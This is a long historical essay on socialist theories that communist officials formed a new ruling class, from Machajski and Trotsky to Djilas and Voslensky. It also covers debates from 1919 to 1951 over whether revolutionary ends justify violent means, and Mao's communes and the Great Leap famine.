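The Soviet officials who abolished Khrushchev's limits on their terms in office in 1966 owned no factories, so under Marx's theory they could not be a ruling class. Bakunin had thought that holding office was enough to create one. Socialists argued about this for a century after Bakunin, and several who came to agree with him had held high office under communist rule. The question matters to anyone promised that a vanguard's power will be temporary, because a ruling class, unlike administrators who may leave when the job is done, has property and a way of life to defend.

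### Educated workers and permanent leaders

Jan Wacław Machajski, a Polish revolutionary, worked out his theory in Siberia. The tsar's police had arrested him in 1892 for smuggling leaflets to rebellious workers in Łódź. In exile he read through a library of sociology that a fellow exile had brought, and by 1899 he had finished the first part of *The Intellectual Worker*.

Machajski had noticed that Europe's socialist parties were becoming respectable. His former follower Max Nomad (1932), in *White Collars & Horny Hands*, gives the example of the Austrian socialists, who considered a general strike to win the vote but refused to call one for the eight-hour day. Machajski concluded that socialism served the interests of "intellectual workers" such as engineers, administrators and journalists, who lived on the surplus that manual workers produced and would continue to do so after the state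 took over the factories. In *State Socialism* he wrote that the ideal of educated society was public ownership that left other property rights alone. Nobody would inherit a factory under this arrangement, but well-paid parents could still buy their children a better education. He therefore told manual workers to keep striking for higher wages until all incomes were equal.

Marshall Shatz, in *Jan Waclaw Machajski*, calls this the first systematic theory of socialism as the ideology of a new class of would-be rulers. The theory owed much to Bakunin, though Machajski did not believe that abolishing the state at once would prevent a new oppression. He was less successful at predicting which socialists would bring the new class to power. According to *Intelligentsia Socialism and the "Workers' Revolution"* (1969), he expected the educated class to pursue power mainly through democratic socialists,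 and Nomad reported in 1921 that the Bolsheviks had turned out better than he feared.

His new class was also far too large. By official figures, the Soviet Union had 37 million intellectual workers and 73 million manual workers in 1977. Many of the intellectual workers were teachers and doctors who earned less than a skilled factory worker and didn't give orders to anyone.

The German-born sociologist Robert Michels looked at leaders instead. He had belonged to the German Social Democrats, who had more than 800,000 members by 1911. The party elected its officers at every level, yet the same men stayed in charge for decades. *Political Parties*, which Michels published that year, explained why. Hundreds of thousands of members cannot meet to decide how to answer a lockout, so they elect delegates. As the work becomes technical, the party hires full-time officials who learn the law, the budget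 and parliamentary procedure. These officials also run the party's newspapers and control its funds, which gives them a large advantage over any challenger. Most members are glad to be spared the work. The officials also have strong personal reasons to keep their posts, since a metalworker who has edited a newspaper for ten years does not want to go back to his lathe.

Michels thought his iron law of oligarchy would hold under socialism too. He argued that whoever administered an enormous collective property would have at least as much influence as a private owner, and might use that influence to secure posts for his children.

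Bukharin, then one of the leaders of the ruling party, replied in *Historical Materialism* (1921) that ordinary people were incompetent only because capitalism had kept them ignorant. He argued that a socialist society would train so many capable organisers that no group could make itself permanent. But he admitted that a ruling stratum might begin to become a class during the transition, and that the outcome would depend on whether production and schooling grew fast enough to prevent it.

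Michels's law has exceptions. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the American printers' union in *Union Democracy* (1956) and found that two organised parties had alternated in office through elections for decades. The union's leaders did not earn vastly more than working printers, so a leader who lost an election could return to his trade without ruin. By contrast, the Bolsheviks banned organised factions within their party in 1921, and officials who lost their posts in the Bolshevik state lost much more than their salaries.

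### Rakovsky on the dangers of holding power

Christian Rakovsky had headed the Soviet government of Ukraine and served as ambassador in London and Paris before Stalin banished him for supporting Trotsky. In August 1928 he wrote from Astrakhan to a fellow oppositionist, and the opposition published the letter the next year as *The "Professional Dangers" of Power*. He wanted to explain why workers had not protested while they watched local officials steal, drink and bully people for years. He wrote that whenever a scandal broke, everyone turned out to have known about it.

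Rakovsky thought some of the danger came from holding power, and would remain even if every inhabitant were a worker and workers governed every other country. Other oppositionists blamed hostile foreign powers and the peasants. Rakovsky argued that when a class takes power, part of it has to exercise that power. At first this is only a division of labour, but the two groups come to live differently. The communist official has a car, a good flat, regular holidays and the maximum party salary, while the communist miner has 50 or 60 roubles a month. Rakovsky said that a factory director who had been a worker a few years earlier could behave like a satrap, and that his outlook had changed as well as his income.

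The workers changed too. Rakovsky argued that governing is a skill people learn by making mistakes, so a perfect constitution is of little use to a class that has never practised using its rights. He blamed Robespierre for replacing elected local officials in Paris with appointed ones. The president of the Revolutionary Tribunal soon complained that nobody would serve as a juror, and when the Convention's men led Robespierre through the streets, they did not fear that the crowd would rescue him.

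Rakovsky proposed abolishing three-quarters of the party apparatus and strictly limiting what the rest could do, but his own account left nobody to carry this out. He wrote that any reform relying on the bureaucracy was utopian, and that the opposition had failed to rouse either the party members or the workers.

By 1930 Rakovsky and three other exiles were describing the officials as a new kind of ruling class, which held state power as its private property. Rakovsky gave in to Stalin in 1934, worn out by years of persecution and, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2025), a Trotskyist publication, badly shaken by Hitler's victory. The police shot him in 1941.

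### Trotsky's queue

Trotsky developed his theory of bureaucracy slowly. Thomas Twiss (2009), in *Trotsky and the Problem of Soviet Bureaucracy*, distinguishes three stages. At first Trotsky complained mainly of inefficiency. From about 1923 he worried that party members were losing control of the party machine. Later he came to treat officials as a separate group with its own interests. He set out his mature theory in *The Revolution Betrayed*, finished in exile in Norway in 1936.

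Trotsky compared Soviet officials to a policeman keeping order in a queue outside a shop. Customers can come when they like if the shop has plenty of goods, but they have to queue if it has too few. When the queue gets long enough, somebody posts a policeman, who then decides who gets something and who has to wait. Trotsky thought the officials had also begun by doing a job that a poor society needed someone to do. Because "Nobody who has wealth to distribute ever omits himself," he thought, they also took a share for themselves.

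Trotsky attributed privilege in the Soviet Union to scarcity, although Soviet Russia had been more equal in 1920, when it was much poorer. He explained that there had been too little to take then. By the 1930s the country produced enough to make a minority comfortable but far too little for everyone, and the government was using unequal pay to make people work harder. In his account, economic growth therefore increased privilege at first, and privilege would shrink only when there was enough for all.

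Trotsky took most of his evidence from Soviet newspapers. Industry exceeded its plan for 1935, but he found that builders had completed only 55.7 per cent of the planned housing. Officials were complaining in print that some of their new homes had no room for a servant. Moscow had shops called "Luxe". Star workers, called Stakhanovites, could earn more than a thousand roubles a month, while the lowest-paid often earned less than a hundred.

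Trotsky's picture explains how an honest official might become corrupt, but scarcity alone does not produce queues. A market rations scarce goods by price, which is hard on the poor but requires no policeman to manage a queue. Soviet shoppers queued because the state set prices below what people would have paid. The Hungarian economist János Kornai took this further in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). He argued that because the state rescued enterprises that lost money, their managers asked for materials and workers almost without limit, and shortages returned however much the country produced. If Kornai was right, the system that employed the policeman also caused the queues, so increasing production would never have made him unnecessary.

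### Why Trotsky refused to call officials a class

Trotsky called the bureaucracy a caste. He pointed out that officials had no shares or bonds and could not leave their positions to their sons. Their superiors appointed them and could dismiss them. Unlike most property owners, they had to hide their income and pretend that their group did not exist. In a passage that Colin Barker quotes, Trotsky compared the bureaucracy to a tumour, which can grow until it strangles the organism but can never become an organism itself.

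Trotsky considered the Soviet Union a degenerated workers' state. He argued that officials had taken political power from the workers, but that the factories and land were still nationalised, which he saw as the revolution's main achievement. He concluded that workers needed a political revolution to throw out the officials and restore free soviets, without changing who owned the factories. He also thought they should defend the Soviet Union in a war.

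The weak point in Trotsky's argument is visible in his own text. He wrote that the means of production belonged to the state and that the state, "so to speak," belonged to the bureaucracy. The International Communist Current's *A Contribution from Russia*, from a small group to Trotsky's left, complains that he described an exploiting class in detail but declined to call it one. It also cites his remark that the Soviet government had the same relation to the whole economy as a capitalist has to a single firm.

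Trotsky was reluctant because he thought the officials' position was unstable. He described three possible futures. If a revolutionary party overthrew the officials, it would restore democracy and cut privileges but keep the planned economy. If a capitalist party overthrew them, it would find many directors and party secretaries willing to serve it, and would have to dismiss fewer of them than the revolutionaries would. If neither happened, the officials would try to turn their privileges into property, because a privilege loses half its worth if its holder cannot pass it on to his children. The director of a trust, for example, would want to become a stockholder. If the officials succeeded, they would become a real possessing class.

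### A new class society, or capitalism without capitalists

Other Marxists thought this had already happened. Bruno Rizzi, an Italian shoe seller, published *La Bureaucratisation du monde* at his own expense in Paris in 1939. He argued that Soviet officials collectively owned the economy and exploited the workers. He called the system bureaucratic collectivism and saw it spreading in fascist Italy, Nazi Germany and Roosevelt's America.

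In his reply that autumn, Trotsky conceded that if the coming war did not lead to workers' revolutions, or if workers took power in advanced countries and again lost it to officials, Marxists would have to admit that the bureaucracy was a new exploiting class. They would also have to accept that the socialist programme was a utopia. An agent of Stalin murdered him in 1940, before the war ended. His widow, Natalia Sedova, broke with his followers in 1951 because they still called the Soviet Union a workers' state.

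Max Shachtman, an American who left Trotsky's movement in 1940, made probably the best argument against Trotsky's claim that the workers were still the ruling class in an economic sense. A capitalist can keep his factory after losing control of the government, but workers can own nationalised industry only by controlling the state that holds it. Shachtman reasoned that when the workers lost the state, they lost the property as well.

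James Burnham, who left at about the same time, gave the idea its widest audience in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941). He said that owning something means controlling access to it and getting favoured treatment when its products are shared out. By that test Soviet managers were owners, and he expected managers to replace capitalists everywhere. He also expected Germany to win the Second World War. George Orwell later observed that Burnham tended to predict that whatever was happening at the time of writing would continue.

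The Palestinian-born Trotskyist Tony Cliff admired *The Revolution Betrayed*, and in 1993 he still praised its contrast between socialism and Stalin's Russia. But he had concluded in 1948, unlike Trotsky, that the Soviet Union was state capitalist. Trotsky had already complained that the term was popular because nobody knew exactly what it meant. Cliff argued that a plan had replaced competition inside the country, but the state still had to compete with Western powers in producing weapons. That pressure made officials hold down consumption and invest in heavy industry, much as competition makes a company reinvest its profits. The theory explains why Soviet planners gave steel such priority over consumer goods like shoes. However, it requires a broad definition of capitalism, since Soviet enterprises did not compete with one another for customers and could not normally go bankrupt.

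The dispute continued after all the people it first concerned had died. In 1979 the Belgian economist Ernest Mandel was still defending Trotsky's side against the American Marxist Paul Sweezy in *Why The Soviet Bureaucracy is not a New Ruling Class*.

### Djilas and ownership without title

Milovan Djilas was one of the four or five most powerful men in communist Yugoslavia until the party stripped him of his posts in January 1954. This came after he published articles asking for more democracy and a story about officials' wives snubbing a general's young bride because she was an actress. He was in prison for supporting the Hungarian uprising of 1956 when a New York publisher brought out his book *The New Class* in 1957. A Yugoslav court sentenced him to seven more years for the book.

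Djilas began with the Roman idea that owning a thing means being able to use it, enjoy its products and dispose of it. He argued that Communist officials, as a body, did all three with nationalised property. They alone set wages, decided what to build and distributed the national income. No single official owned much. His share in the common property came with his post, a little like a partner's share in a firm, which he cannot sell to outsiders.

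Djilas limited the class to the political bureaucracy, the people whose administrative power gave them privileges. Most party members and most engineers were outside it. Michał Zacharias notes in *Intelligentsia and a new class* that Djilas gave party officials roughly the role that Machajski had given the whole intelligentsia. This was an improvement, since it no longer counted all educated workers, such as village schoolteachers, as exploiters.

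Djilas also argued that the new class formed only after the communists took power, whereas merchants and manufacturers had grown rich under kings and nobles before they won political power. The communists were a party of professional revolutionaries with very little property when they took power, and the new class formed from the people they then appointed to posts. He did not claim that they had planned this, and many of them had been ready to die for equality.

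Djilas's argument implies that communist officials had a personal reason to break any promise to give up power. An official who lost power would also lose his income, his flat and his influence over his children's future. Free elections therefore threatened him in a way they did not threaten a capitalist such as an American manufacturer, who would keep his house and his business if his party lost.

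### The lists of posts

Mikhail Voslensky's *Nomenklatura*, which appeared in German in 1980, added administrative detail to these theories. Voslensky was a Soviet historian who had worked close to the Central Committee's staff before staying in the West in 1972. The nomenklatura was a set of lists of posts whose appointments the party controlled. In 1923 the central party apparatus listed about 3,500 posts that nobody could fill without its decision. Party committees in every region and district came to keep their own lists, and the practice Rakovsky had complained of in 1928 became the ordinary way of staffing the country. The posts included factory directors, newspaper editors and judges, as well as the chairmen of soviets, whom the party chose before voters or deputies elected them.

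Voslensky wrote that these officials had property because they had power, while for capitalists it is the other way around. People on the lists were rarely removed, so a man who had ruined a shoe factory might be put in charge of a theatre.

A senior official in Moscow bought good food with special coupons at unmarked shops. A separate department of the health ministry ran clinics and hospitals for him and his family. His post could also get him a better flat without the usual wait, a country house at a low rent, a car, and places at closed holiday resorts. The head of a Central Committee section earned about 450 roubles a month, less than three times the average Soviet wage in 1980, but these privileges set his standard of living apart more than his salary did. Access to goods was worth more than cash because people with savings could still be unable to buy decent meat.

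Voslensky knew these offices firsthand, but he had broken with them and wrote to expose them. The British sociologist Mervyn Matthews drew a broadly similar picture in *Privilege in the Soviet Union* (1978), using published Soviet materials and emigrants' recollections.

Soviet officials could help their children into the institutes that trained diplomats and foreign-trade officials, though they could not bequeath their own posts. Brezhnev's son became first deputy minister of foreign trade, and his son-in-law became first deputy minister of the interior. Children of educated parents who were not officials also had an advantage. In 1963 the Soviet sociologist Vladimir Shubkin followed school leavers in the Novosibirsk region and found that 82 per cent of those from urban professional families went on to further study, compared with 10 per cent of farm workers' children. This looks more like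 Machajski's class of educated people than Djilas's class of party officials. Inheritance was weak at the very top. Most of Brezhnev's Politburo came from peasant or working-class homes, and leaders' children usually went into comfortable careers in diplomacy or research instead of party leadership.

### How many there were and how much they took

No Soviet government published the number of its privileged officials, so every estimate depends on whom its author counted as privileged. Trotsky, working from fragmentary data, began with an official figure of 55,000 people in the directing staff of the central state apparatus in late 1933. He then allowed for the army, police, party and republics, and arrived at 400,000 to 500,000 people in the "commanding upper circles". Adding local officials, factory managers, shop managers and the heads of 250,000 collective farms brought his total to five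 or six million administrators. He acknowledged that these totals were rough.

Matthews used a much narrower definition, counting people who earned at least three or four times the average and had access to special benefits. He found about a quarter of a million in the early 1970s. Voslensky used census tables of people in leading positions to estimate 750,000, or some three million with their families, a little over 1 per cent of the population. Counts that include every post on any committee's list run to around two million. The figures conflict less than they seem to, since a district newspaper editor could be on a list without having access to the shops closed to the public.

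The Soviet elite's share of consumption is even harder to estimate. Trotsky guessed that the top 15 or 20 per cent of the population consumed not much less than everyone else put together, which would make them, on average, roughly four to six times better off. He acknowledged that he had no income data. He also wrote that wages were more unequal in the Soviet Union than in the West, but that distribution was more democratic than in any Western country. Both claims can be true, because the richest people in the West lived on property rather than wages.

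Wages became much more equal after Stalin. Western economists who reconstructed Soviet earnings found that a worker at the ninetieth percentile earned more than seven times as much as one at the tenth in 1946, but only about three times as much by the late 1960s. Defenders of the Soviet Union could reasonably argue that a ruling class would not have accepted this change.

These figures are a poor way to detect a small elite. Voslensky's 750,000 officials were about 0.7 per cent of the workforce, so the person at the ninetieth percentile was not one of them. The statistics also left out benefits such as officials' clinics and country houses. If all the officials had lived five times as well as the average worker, they would have taken 3.5 per cent of total income, and cutting their income to the average would have raised everyone else's by just under 3 per cent.

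So a ruling class could have existed without making measured inequality very large. The same calculation also shows that its luxuries did not keep Soviet workers poor. Officials affected living standards far more by deciding how much of the country's output went into steel mills and missiles, which is the part of the case that Cliff understood best.

### Whether a post can make a class

Trotsky's main objection was that officials could neither sell their positions nor leave them to their children. This test seems too strict. Medieval bishops could not bequeath their dioceses, but they controlled a great deal of land and lived off the peasants who worked it. A class in the Marxist sense could likewise control land or factories for centuries while its members changed.

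Security is a better test of a ruling class than inheritance. By Khrushchev's count, Stalin's police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates elected to the Central Committee in 1934. It is hard to call officials owners when one man could have most of them killed. After 1953 they no longer had to fear for their lives, and under Brezhnev their jobs were mostly secure as well. Djilas's thesis therefore describes the Soviet Union of 1970 much better than that of 1937. Trotsky was right in 1936 that the officials' position was not yet settled.

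The theories differ most in what they implied about a breakdown of the system. Rizzi and Burnham thought collective ownership by officials or managers was the next stage of history, so neither gave a reason to expect those officials to divide state industry among themselves. Djilas saw that the class could not survive losing its political monopoly, but he said less about what its members would do next. Cliff's theory at least fits a change in which the same people keep managing the same factories under new legal titles.

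Trotsky gave the most specific forecast. He wrote in 1936 that if the regime fell and no new socialist government replaced it, planning would collapse and state property with it. The stronger enterprises would break away and might become stock companies, the collective farms would disintegrate, and industry and culture would decline catastrophically. Many of the old officials would serve the new order, and he had already argued that they would want to own shares.

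Much of this happened after 1989, when many communist managers became owners, though collective farms held together better than he expected. He was wrong about the timing, because officials went on ruling for more than half a century without privatising state industry. He was also wrong that workers would fight to keep it nationalised. He expected them to because he thought they still regarded it as theirs. Shachtman had argued in 1940 that it had stopped being theirs when they lost control of the state.

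## The argument over ends and means, 1919 to 1951

Socialists and philosophers argued for three decades about whether a movement may do terrible things for the sake of a free society. Trotsky had led the Red Army in the civil war and defended its methods in print. He thought Stalin's officials had betrayed the revolution, but he never thought the Bolsheviks had been wrong to kill for it.

### The case for using force

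In 1919 Kautsky attacked the Bolsheviks' terror and accused them of betraying the sacredness of human life, a principle they had proclaimed. Trotsky replied in *Terrorism and Communism* (1920) by asking whether one may kill a murderer who is raising a knife over a child, whether slaves may revolt, and whether prisoners may kill their jailers to get free. If life is always sacred, he argued, people must give up revolution as well as war.

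The argument for revolutionary force is strongest when it includes the deaths that the old order causes. People die of hunger and dangerous work, and about ten million soldiers had just died in the First World War. Suppose that a revolution would end such deaths and that no election, strike or reform could. If a movement refuses to use force, the deaths continue, and it is hard to see why they should count for less than deaths in a revolution. Trotsky thought leniency had already led to deaths. The Bolsheviks released General Pyotr Krasnov on his word of honour in 1917, and he later led forces against them on the Don.

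Trotsky's best precedent was the American Civil War, when Abraham Lincoln's government detained suspected Confederate sympathisers and suppressed hostile newspapers. But Lincoln stood for re-election in 1864, during the war, so voters could have removed him.

In *Tactics and Ethics* (1919), the Hungarian philosopher György Lukács argued that people are responsible for what they fail to do as well as for what they do. Only months earlier, according to *Lukács and the Tragedy of Revolution*, he had written that mere faith in a better future could not justify a new tyranny. Now he wrote that a communist must feel responsible for everyone who dies in the struggle, as if he had killed them himself, and that defenders of capitalism bore the same responsibility for the wars and oppression it would bring.

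Lukács admitted that nobody could predict the right moment for socialism as astronomers predict a comet, and that people could know only that it was possible. Yet he concluded that a socialist who saw the possibility had "no choice and no hesitation". This does not follow, because a possibility can have a 1 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of coming true, and that difference should matter a great deal.

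### Trotsky's condition and Dewey's reply

In 1920 Trotsky set few limits on terror and called the degree of repression a question of expediency. When critics asked how his methods differed from the tsar's, he answered that the tsar's police had attacked workers, while the Cheka shot landlords, capitalists and generals who wanted to restore the old order.

By 1938 Trotsky was in exile in Mexico, and several of his critics were saying that his morals were no different from Stalin's. He answered them that year in *Their Morals and Ours*. In its closing part, he agreed that only an end can justify a means, but added that the end needs justifying too. His end was to increase human power over nature and abolish the power of people over one another. A means was permissible only if it "really leads" to liberation. He therefore ruled out turning some workers against others, trying to make the masses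 happy without their participation, and teaching them to worship leaders. He said there was no greater crime than deceiving the masses, as Stalin did with his staged trials.

These are real limits, and the Bolsheviks seem to have broken at least one of them when they crushed the Kronstadt sailors. Trotsky denied this, saying the sailors of 1921 were no longer the revolutionaries of 1917. He also took full responsibility for a 1919 decree that made hostages of officers' relatives. He said the decree had led to hardly any executions, and that a slave who uses violence to break his chains is not the moral equal of the owner who chained him.

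The American philosopher John Dewey had chaired the commission that investigated the Moscow trials and cleared Trotsky. Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means. But he distinguished the outcome people have in mind, which can guide their work as the idea of a house guides its builder, from the outcome they get. So revolutionaries who sincerely believe their methods will free people have not justified those methods until they have examined what the methods actually do.

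Dewey thought Trotsky had not examined whether his means would achieve his ends. Trotsky wrote that revolutionary morality "deduces a rule for conduct from the laws of the development of society", above all from the class struggle. Dewey compared this to a doctor who deduces the only way to health from a law of biology and sees no need to investigate further. He did not rule out class struggle as a means, but people can carry it on in many ways, and even a true law that classes struggle would not show which of those ways leads to freedom.

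A Marxist could reply that the law summarises a great deal of historical evidence. That evidence might show that classes will fight, but not that the winning party will free everyone afterwards. Dewey was slightly unfair to Trotsky, who had rejected assassination by lone terrorists partly because he thought experience showed it did not work. Trotsky was much less willing to test his own government's methods against experience. According to Novack (1965), he wanted to answer Dewey but other work prevented him.

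### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A movement can take power by force, but 100,000 people will die. If it later gives up that power, the free society it leaves behind will save a million people who would otherwise have died of poverty and war. If it keeps power, it will save nobody and its police will kill another 200,000.

If the chance that the movement gives up power is 50 per cent, it can expect to save 500,000 lives and cause 200,000 deaths, a net gain of 300,000 lives. If the chance is 10 per cent, it can expect to save 100,000 lives and cause 280,000 deaths, a net loss of 180,000. Expected lives saved and deaths are equal at 25 per cent. Taking power causes the same number of deaths in each case, so whether the result is a net gain or loss depends entirely on how likely the rulers are to leave.

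The calculation also depends on the alternatives. If peaceful reform could be expected to save 300,000 lives, revolution would be the better choice only if its chance of ending in freedom were above 50 per cent. Trotsky's claim that only revolution could free people therefore needs its own evidence.

A larger imagined benefit makes the required chance very small:

| Lives saved if the rulers give up power | Chance needed to break even |
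| --- | --- |
| 1 million | 25% |
| 10 million | about 3% |
| 1 billion | about 0.03% |

With a billion lives to save, a 2 per cent chance of success would justify killing ten million people at the start instead of 100,000. Nobody can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance from a 0.02 per cent chance when the event has never happened before. The people who want the power usually estimate the benefit too, and they can always imagine a longer and happier future. A careful revolutionary could assign smaller probabilities to bigger promises, but he would still have to decide how much smaller.

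### How sure a revolutionary has to be

Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born writer, left the Communist Party in 1938. His novel *Darkness at Noon* (1940) is about Rubashov, an old revolutionary in prison who resembles the defendants in the Moscow trials. Rubashov's interrogator, Ivanov, points out that epidemics and natural disasters kill millions of people pointlessly every year. He asks why the party should shrink from sacrificing a few hundred thousand for the most promising experiment in history. Rubashov finds this hard to answer because he has sacrificed comrades on the same reasoning. He is horrified that the party's leader might be right, since only later events can show whether he is, and everyone involved will be dead by then. Rubashov eventually confesses to crimes he did not commit, as a last service to the party.

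The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought Koestler had portrayed Marxism as cruder than it was. In *Humanism and Terror* (1947) he argued that liberal countries also relied on violence, in their colonies and against their own workers, so nobody could choose to be innocent of violence. He thought people should ask whether a government's violence was helping to create a society that would need less of it. He found little sign of this in the Soviet Union, but he would neither join the communists nor condemn them while there was still some hope that they would succeed.

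Merleau-Ponty's defence was therefore conditional, but he did not say how long people should wait or what would show that the hope had failed. He stopped waiting after the Korean War began in 1950 and criticised his earlier position in *Adventures of the Dialectic* (1955).

A consistent revolutionary can answer the objection that the end is uncertain by replying that doing nothing has uncertain results too, as Lukács saw, and that people who demand certainty can never act. But a revolutionary who gives this answer must estimate the chance of success, name evidence that would lower it, and change course if it falls too far. He also needs critics who are free to tell him that it has fallen, a point close to Luxemburg's complaint about the Bolsheviks in 1918.

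### What the methods do to the people who use them

Victor Serge, born in Brussels to Russian exiles, worked for the Bolsheviks from 1919 and later spent years in Stalin's prisons and in internal exile. While translating Trotsky's pamphlet into French, he decided it needed a reply. In his 1940 essay, *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours*, Serge agreed with Trotsky that civil war requires harsh measures. But he thought institutions, like tools, had to suit their purpose. He asked how anyone could found a republic of free workers with the Cheka, which judged people in secret from files and gave them no right to a defence. Stalin had not needed a violent counter-revolution, because he could use institutions that others had built.

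Serge also worried about the Bolshevik habit of thought that separated what critics "subjectively" meant from what they "objectively" did. In 1928, Stalin's interrogators told members of the opposition that they were sincere revolutionaries who were objectively helping the enemy. Trotsky later used the same reasoning to accuse Andrés Nin, a Spanish revolutionary and former ally, of treason. Stalinists also accused Nin of treason, and Stalin's agents murdered him in 1937.

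Serge did not think this outcome was inevitable. Writing in *New International* (1939), he accepted that early Bolshevism had contained the germ of Stalinism but insisted that it also contained "many other germs". In another essay, Serge (1945) offered the party's internal oppositions as proof. If he was right, the choice of methods affected whether Stalinism or something else developed.

In the worked example, suppose the movement has a 40 per cent chance of giving up power if it keeps independent courts and elections, and a 15 per cent chance if it abolishes them. Abolishing them would then change the expected result from a gain of 180,000 lives to a loss of 120,000. It might also help the movement win, so a complete calculation would have to include both effects.

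Serge's objection is that revolutionaries will change once they are in power, so they cannot answer it just by saying that they are good people. They can answer it by counting this danger among the consequences of their actions and protecting the institutions that could later remove them from power. Trotsky blamed Russia's poverty and isolation for what happened. He had a point, but the Bolsheviks knew in 1917 that Russia was poor and might end up alone, so they should have lowered their estimate of success.

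### The people who pay and the people who benefit

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand during the Second World War. In it he criticised "utopian engineering", the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. He argued that such a large change hurts many people, so the planners have to ignore many complaints and find it hard to notice the ones that show the plan is failing. Changing everything at once also prevents them from telling which measure caused which result. The work will take longer than their lifetimes, and their successors may want a different society. Popper preferred to tackle the worst evils one at a time, so that people could see the results and correct mistakes.

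Popper added in a 1947 lecture that nobody should treat the misery of one generation as a means to the happiness of later ones. The people who starve while the state builds steel mills do not live in the flats later built with the steel. He accepted violence against a tyranny that made peaceful reform impossible, but only to create a government that people could reform without violence. This exception fits the overthrow of the tsar much better than the closing of the Constituent Assembly.

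Revolutionaries can fairly reply that the old order also sacrifices people, including conscripts and miners, for the benefit of others. They can also offer their own lives, as many did. But a volunteer's consent does not cover a peasant who never joined the movement. A revolutionary could instead say that only the total good matters, no matter who is sacrificed for it. That is consistent, but he then has no objection in principle to a factory owner who works people to death if the profits make the country richer for their grandchildren.

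### Acts that no result excuses

The French writer Albert Camus argued in *The Rebel* (1951) that a slave who refuses an order claims a dignity that belongs to everyone. A rebel who then uses other people as material for a future society contradicts that claim. Like Trotsky, Camus asked what could justify the end, but he answered that only the means could.

Camus admired Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian Socialist Revolutionary who set out to kill Grand Duke Sergei with a bomb in February 1905. Kaliayev let the grand duke's carriage pass because there were children in it. He killed the grand duke two days later and went to the gallows without asking for mercy. Camus thought that killing might sometimes be unavoidable but could never be excused, and that the killer should be ready to give up his own life. This principle might restrain an assassin, but it offers little help to a government at war, whose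 officials cannot all die for the people they kill.

Lukács had learned from the same group of terrorists. Boris Savinkov, who helped organise the attack on the grand duke, later wrote a novel about people who believed that murder was unpardonable but necessary. Lukács concluded that murder could be moral only if the killer accepted that it was never permissible and sacrificed his own purity for others. Later in 1919 he was a commissar in Hungary's short-lived communist government and, by his own account, had eight soldiers shot after their battalion fled. His theory required him to feel guilty about the shootings but still allowed him to order them.

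The claim that some acts are wrong whatever follows is the hardest for a revolutionary like Trotsky to answer. His example of the murderer and the child is a good argument against a ban on all killing, but not against a narrower ban on killing people who threaten nobody. An officer's daughter held hostage, unlike the man with the knife, is not attacking anyone. To defend the hostage decree, Trotsky had to hold that any act is permissible if enough depends on it. He could hold this view consistently, but he would then have no rule against killing ten million people if someone promised it would save a billion.

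## Mao's theory of a new bourgeoisie in the party, 1958 to 1976

The largest loss of life under any of these movements followed a promise that communism was close. The Chinese Communist Party, led by Mao Zedong, won power in 1949 and had put almost all of China's peasants into cooperative farms by the end of 1956. In 1958 it began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to multiply farm and steel output within a few years, mostly by making people work harder and in larger groups.

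On 29 August 1958 the Central Committee called for the cooperatives to merge into "people's communes" of about 2,000 households, in a resolution translated in Foreign Languages Press' *People's Communes in China* (1958). Each commune would run farms, workshops, schools and a militia. Members would eat in communal dining rooms, and many communes served the meals free. By the end of September about 122 million households belonged to communes, according to Taiwan Today, which was hostile to the communists.

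Under the resolution's timetable, collective property would become the property of the whole people within three or four years in some places, and in five, six or more years elsewhere. Some years after that, once goods were plentiful and people's morals had improved, everyone would receive goods according to need. The state's only role would then be to defend the country against foreign attack. The Central Committee thought communism was "no longer a remote future event". An errata slip in the English edition changes "After another few years" in one passage to "Then, after a number of years". This may only correct a translation, but it makes the timetable vaguer.

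### The famine

The plan assumed harvests much larger than the real ones. The resolution claimed that farm output had at least doubled, and in some places had grown more than tenfold. Local officials competed to report records, and the government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, which it later revised to 200 million. State buyers used such reports to decide how much grain to take. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes and they took roughly two-fifths of it, though they later sold some back to the villages. The free dining rooms had already used up much of the reserves.

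Russian peasants forced Lenin to change policy in 1921 by hiding grain and planting less. Commune members had much less leverage. The commune controlled the land, assigned the work and cooked the food, so officials could stop feeding people who resisted.

In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap in a private letter to Mao. Mao had him dismissed and started a campaign against "rightists", which gave officials a strong reason not to report hunger. That August, *Long Live the People's Communes!* (1959), published in the party newspaper Renmin Ribao, declared that the communes were developing soundly, but the death rate peaked the next year.

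Most scholarly estimates put excess deaths between 1958 and 1962 at about 16 million to 45 million. The American demographer Ansley Coale calculated about 16.5 million from official death rates, and about 27 million after correcting for unregistered deaths. The historian Cao Shuji estimated 32.5 million from local annals. Frank Dikötter, who worked in provincial party archives, put the total at 45 million or more in *Mao's Great Famine* (2010).

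The estimates also differ because excess deaths are those above the normal death rate, and scholars disagree about what that rate was. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal rate by one death per thousand people a year lowers the estimate by about 2.6 million over four years. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks Dikötter's normal rate is implausibly low.

By 1962 the party had closed the dining rooms and given families back their small private plots. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, told a large meeting of officials that human error had caused more of the disaster than nature had.

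### A privileged stratum in the Soviet Union

Mao came to think that the main threat to communism was in the ruling party itself. *On Khrushchov's Phoney Communism and Its Historical Lessons for the World*, published in July 1964 by the party's two leading publications, Renmin Ribao and Hongqi, set out this theory. It called the Soviet Programme of 1961, which promised communism within twenty years, a fraud. The Chinese party had made a faster promise only six years earlier, but according to the article, the victory of socialism would take five to ten generations or longer.

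The editors argued that a "privileged stratum" of officials, managers and intellectuals had taken over the Soviet Union and was restoring capitalism. Like Trotsky, they took their evidence from Soviet newspapers. The manager of a furniture factory in Kharkov had run an illegal knitwear workshop and owned 176 neckties. The managers of a silk mill in Uzbekistan had illegally bought more than ten tons of silk and made irregularly hired staff work twelve hours a day.

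These cases show that officials could use public property to get rich, but not that such people ruled the country, since the newspapers were reporting them as criminals and Soviet courts sentenced some large-scale embezzlers to death. The editors also claimed that the privileged stratum received dozens of times an ordinary worker's income, or even a hundred times, which is far more than Western researchers later estimated for senior officials.

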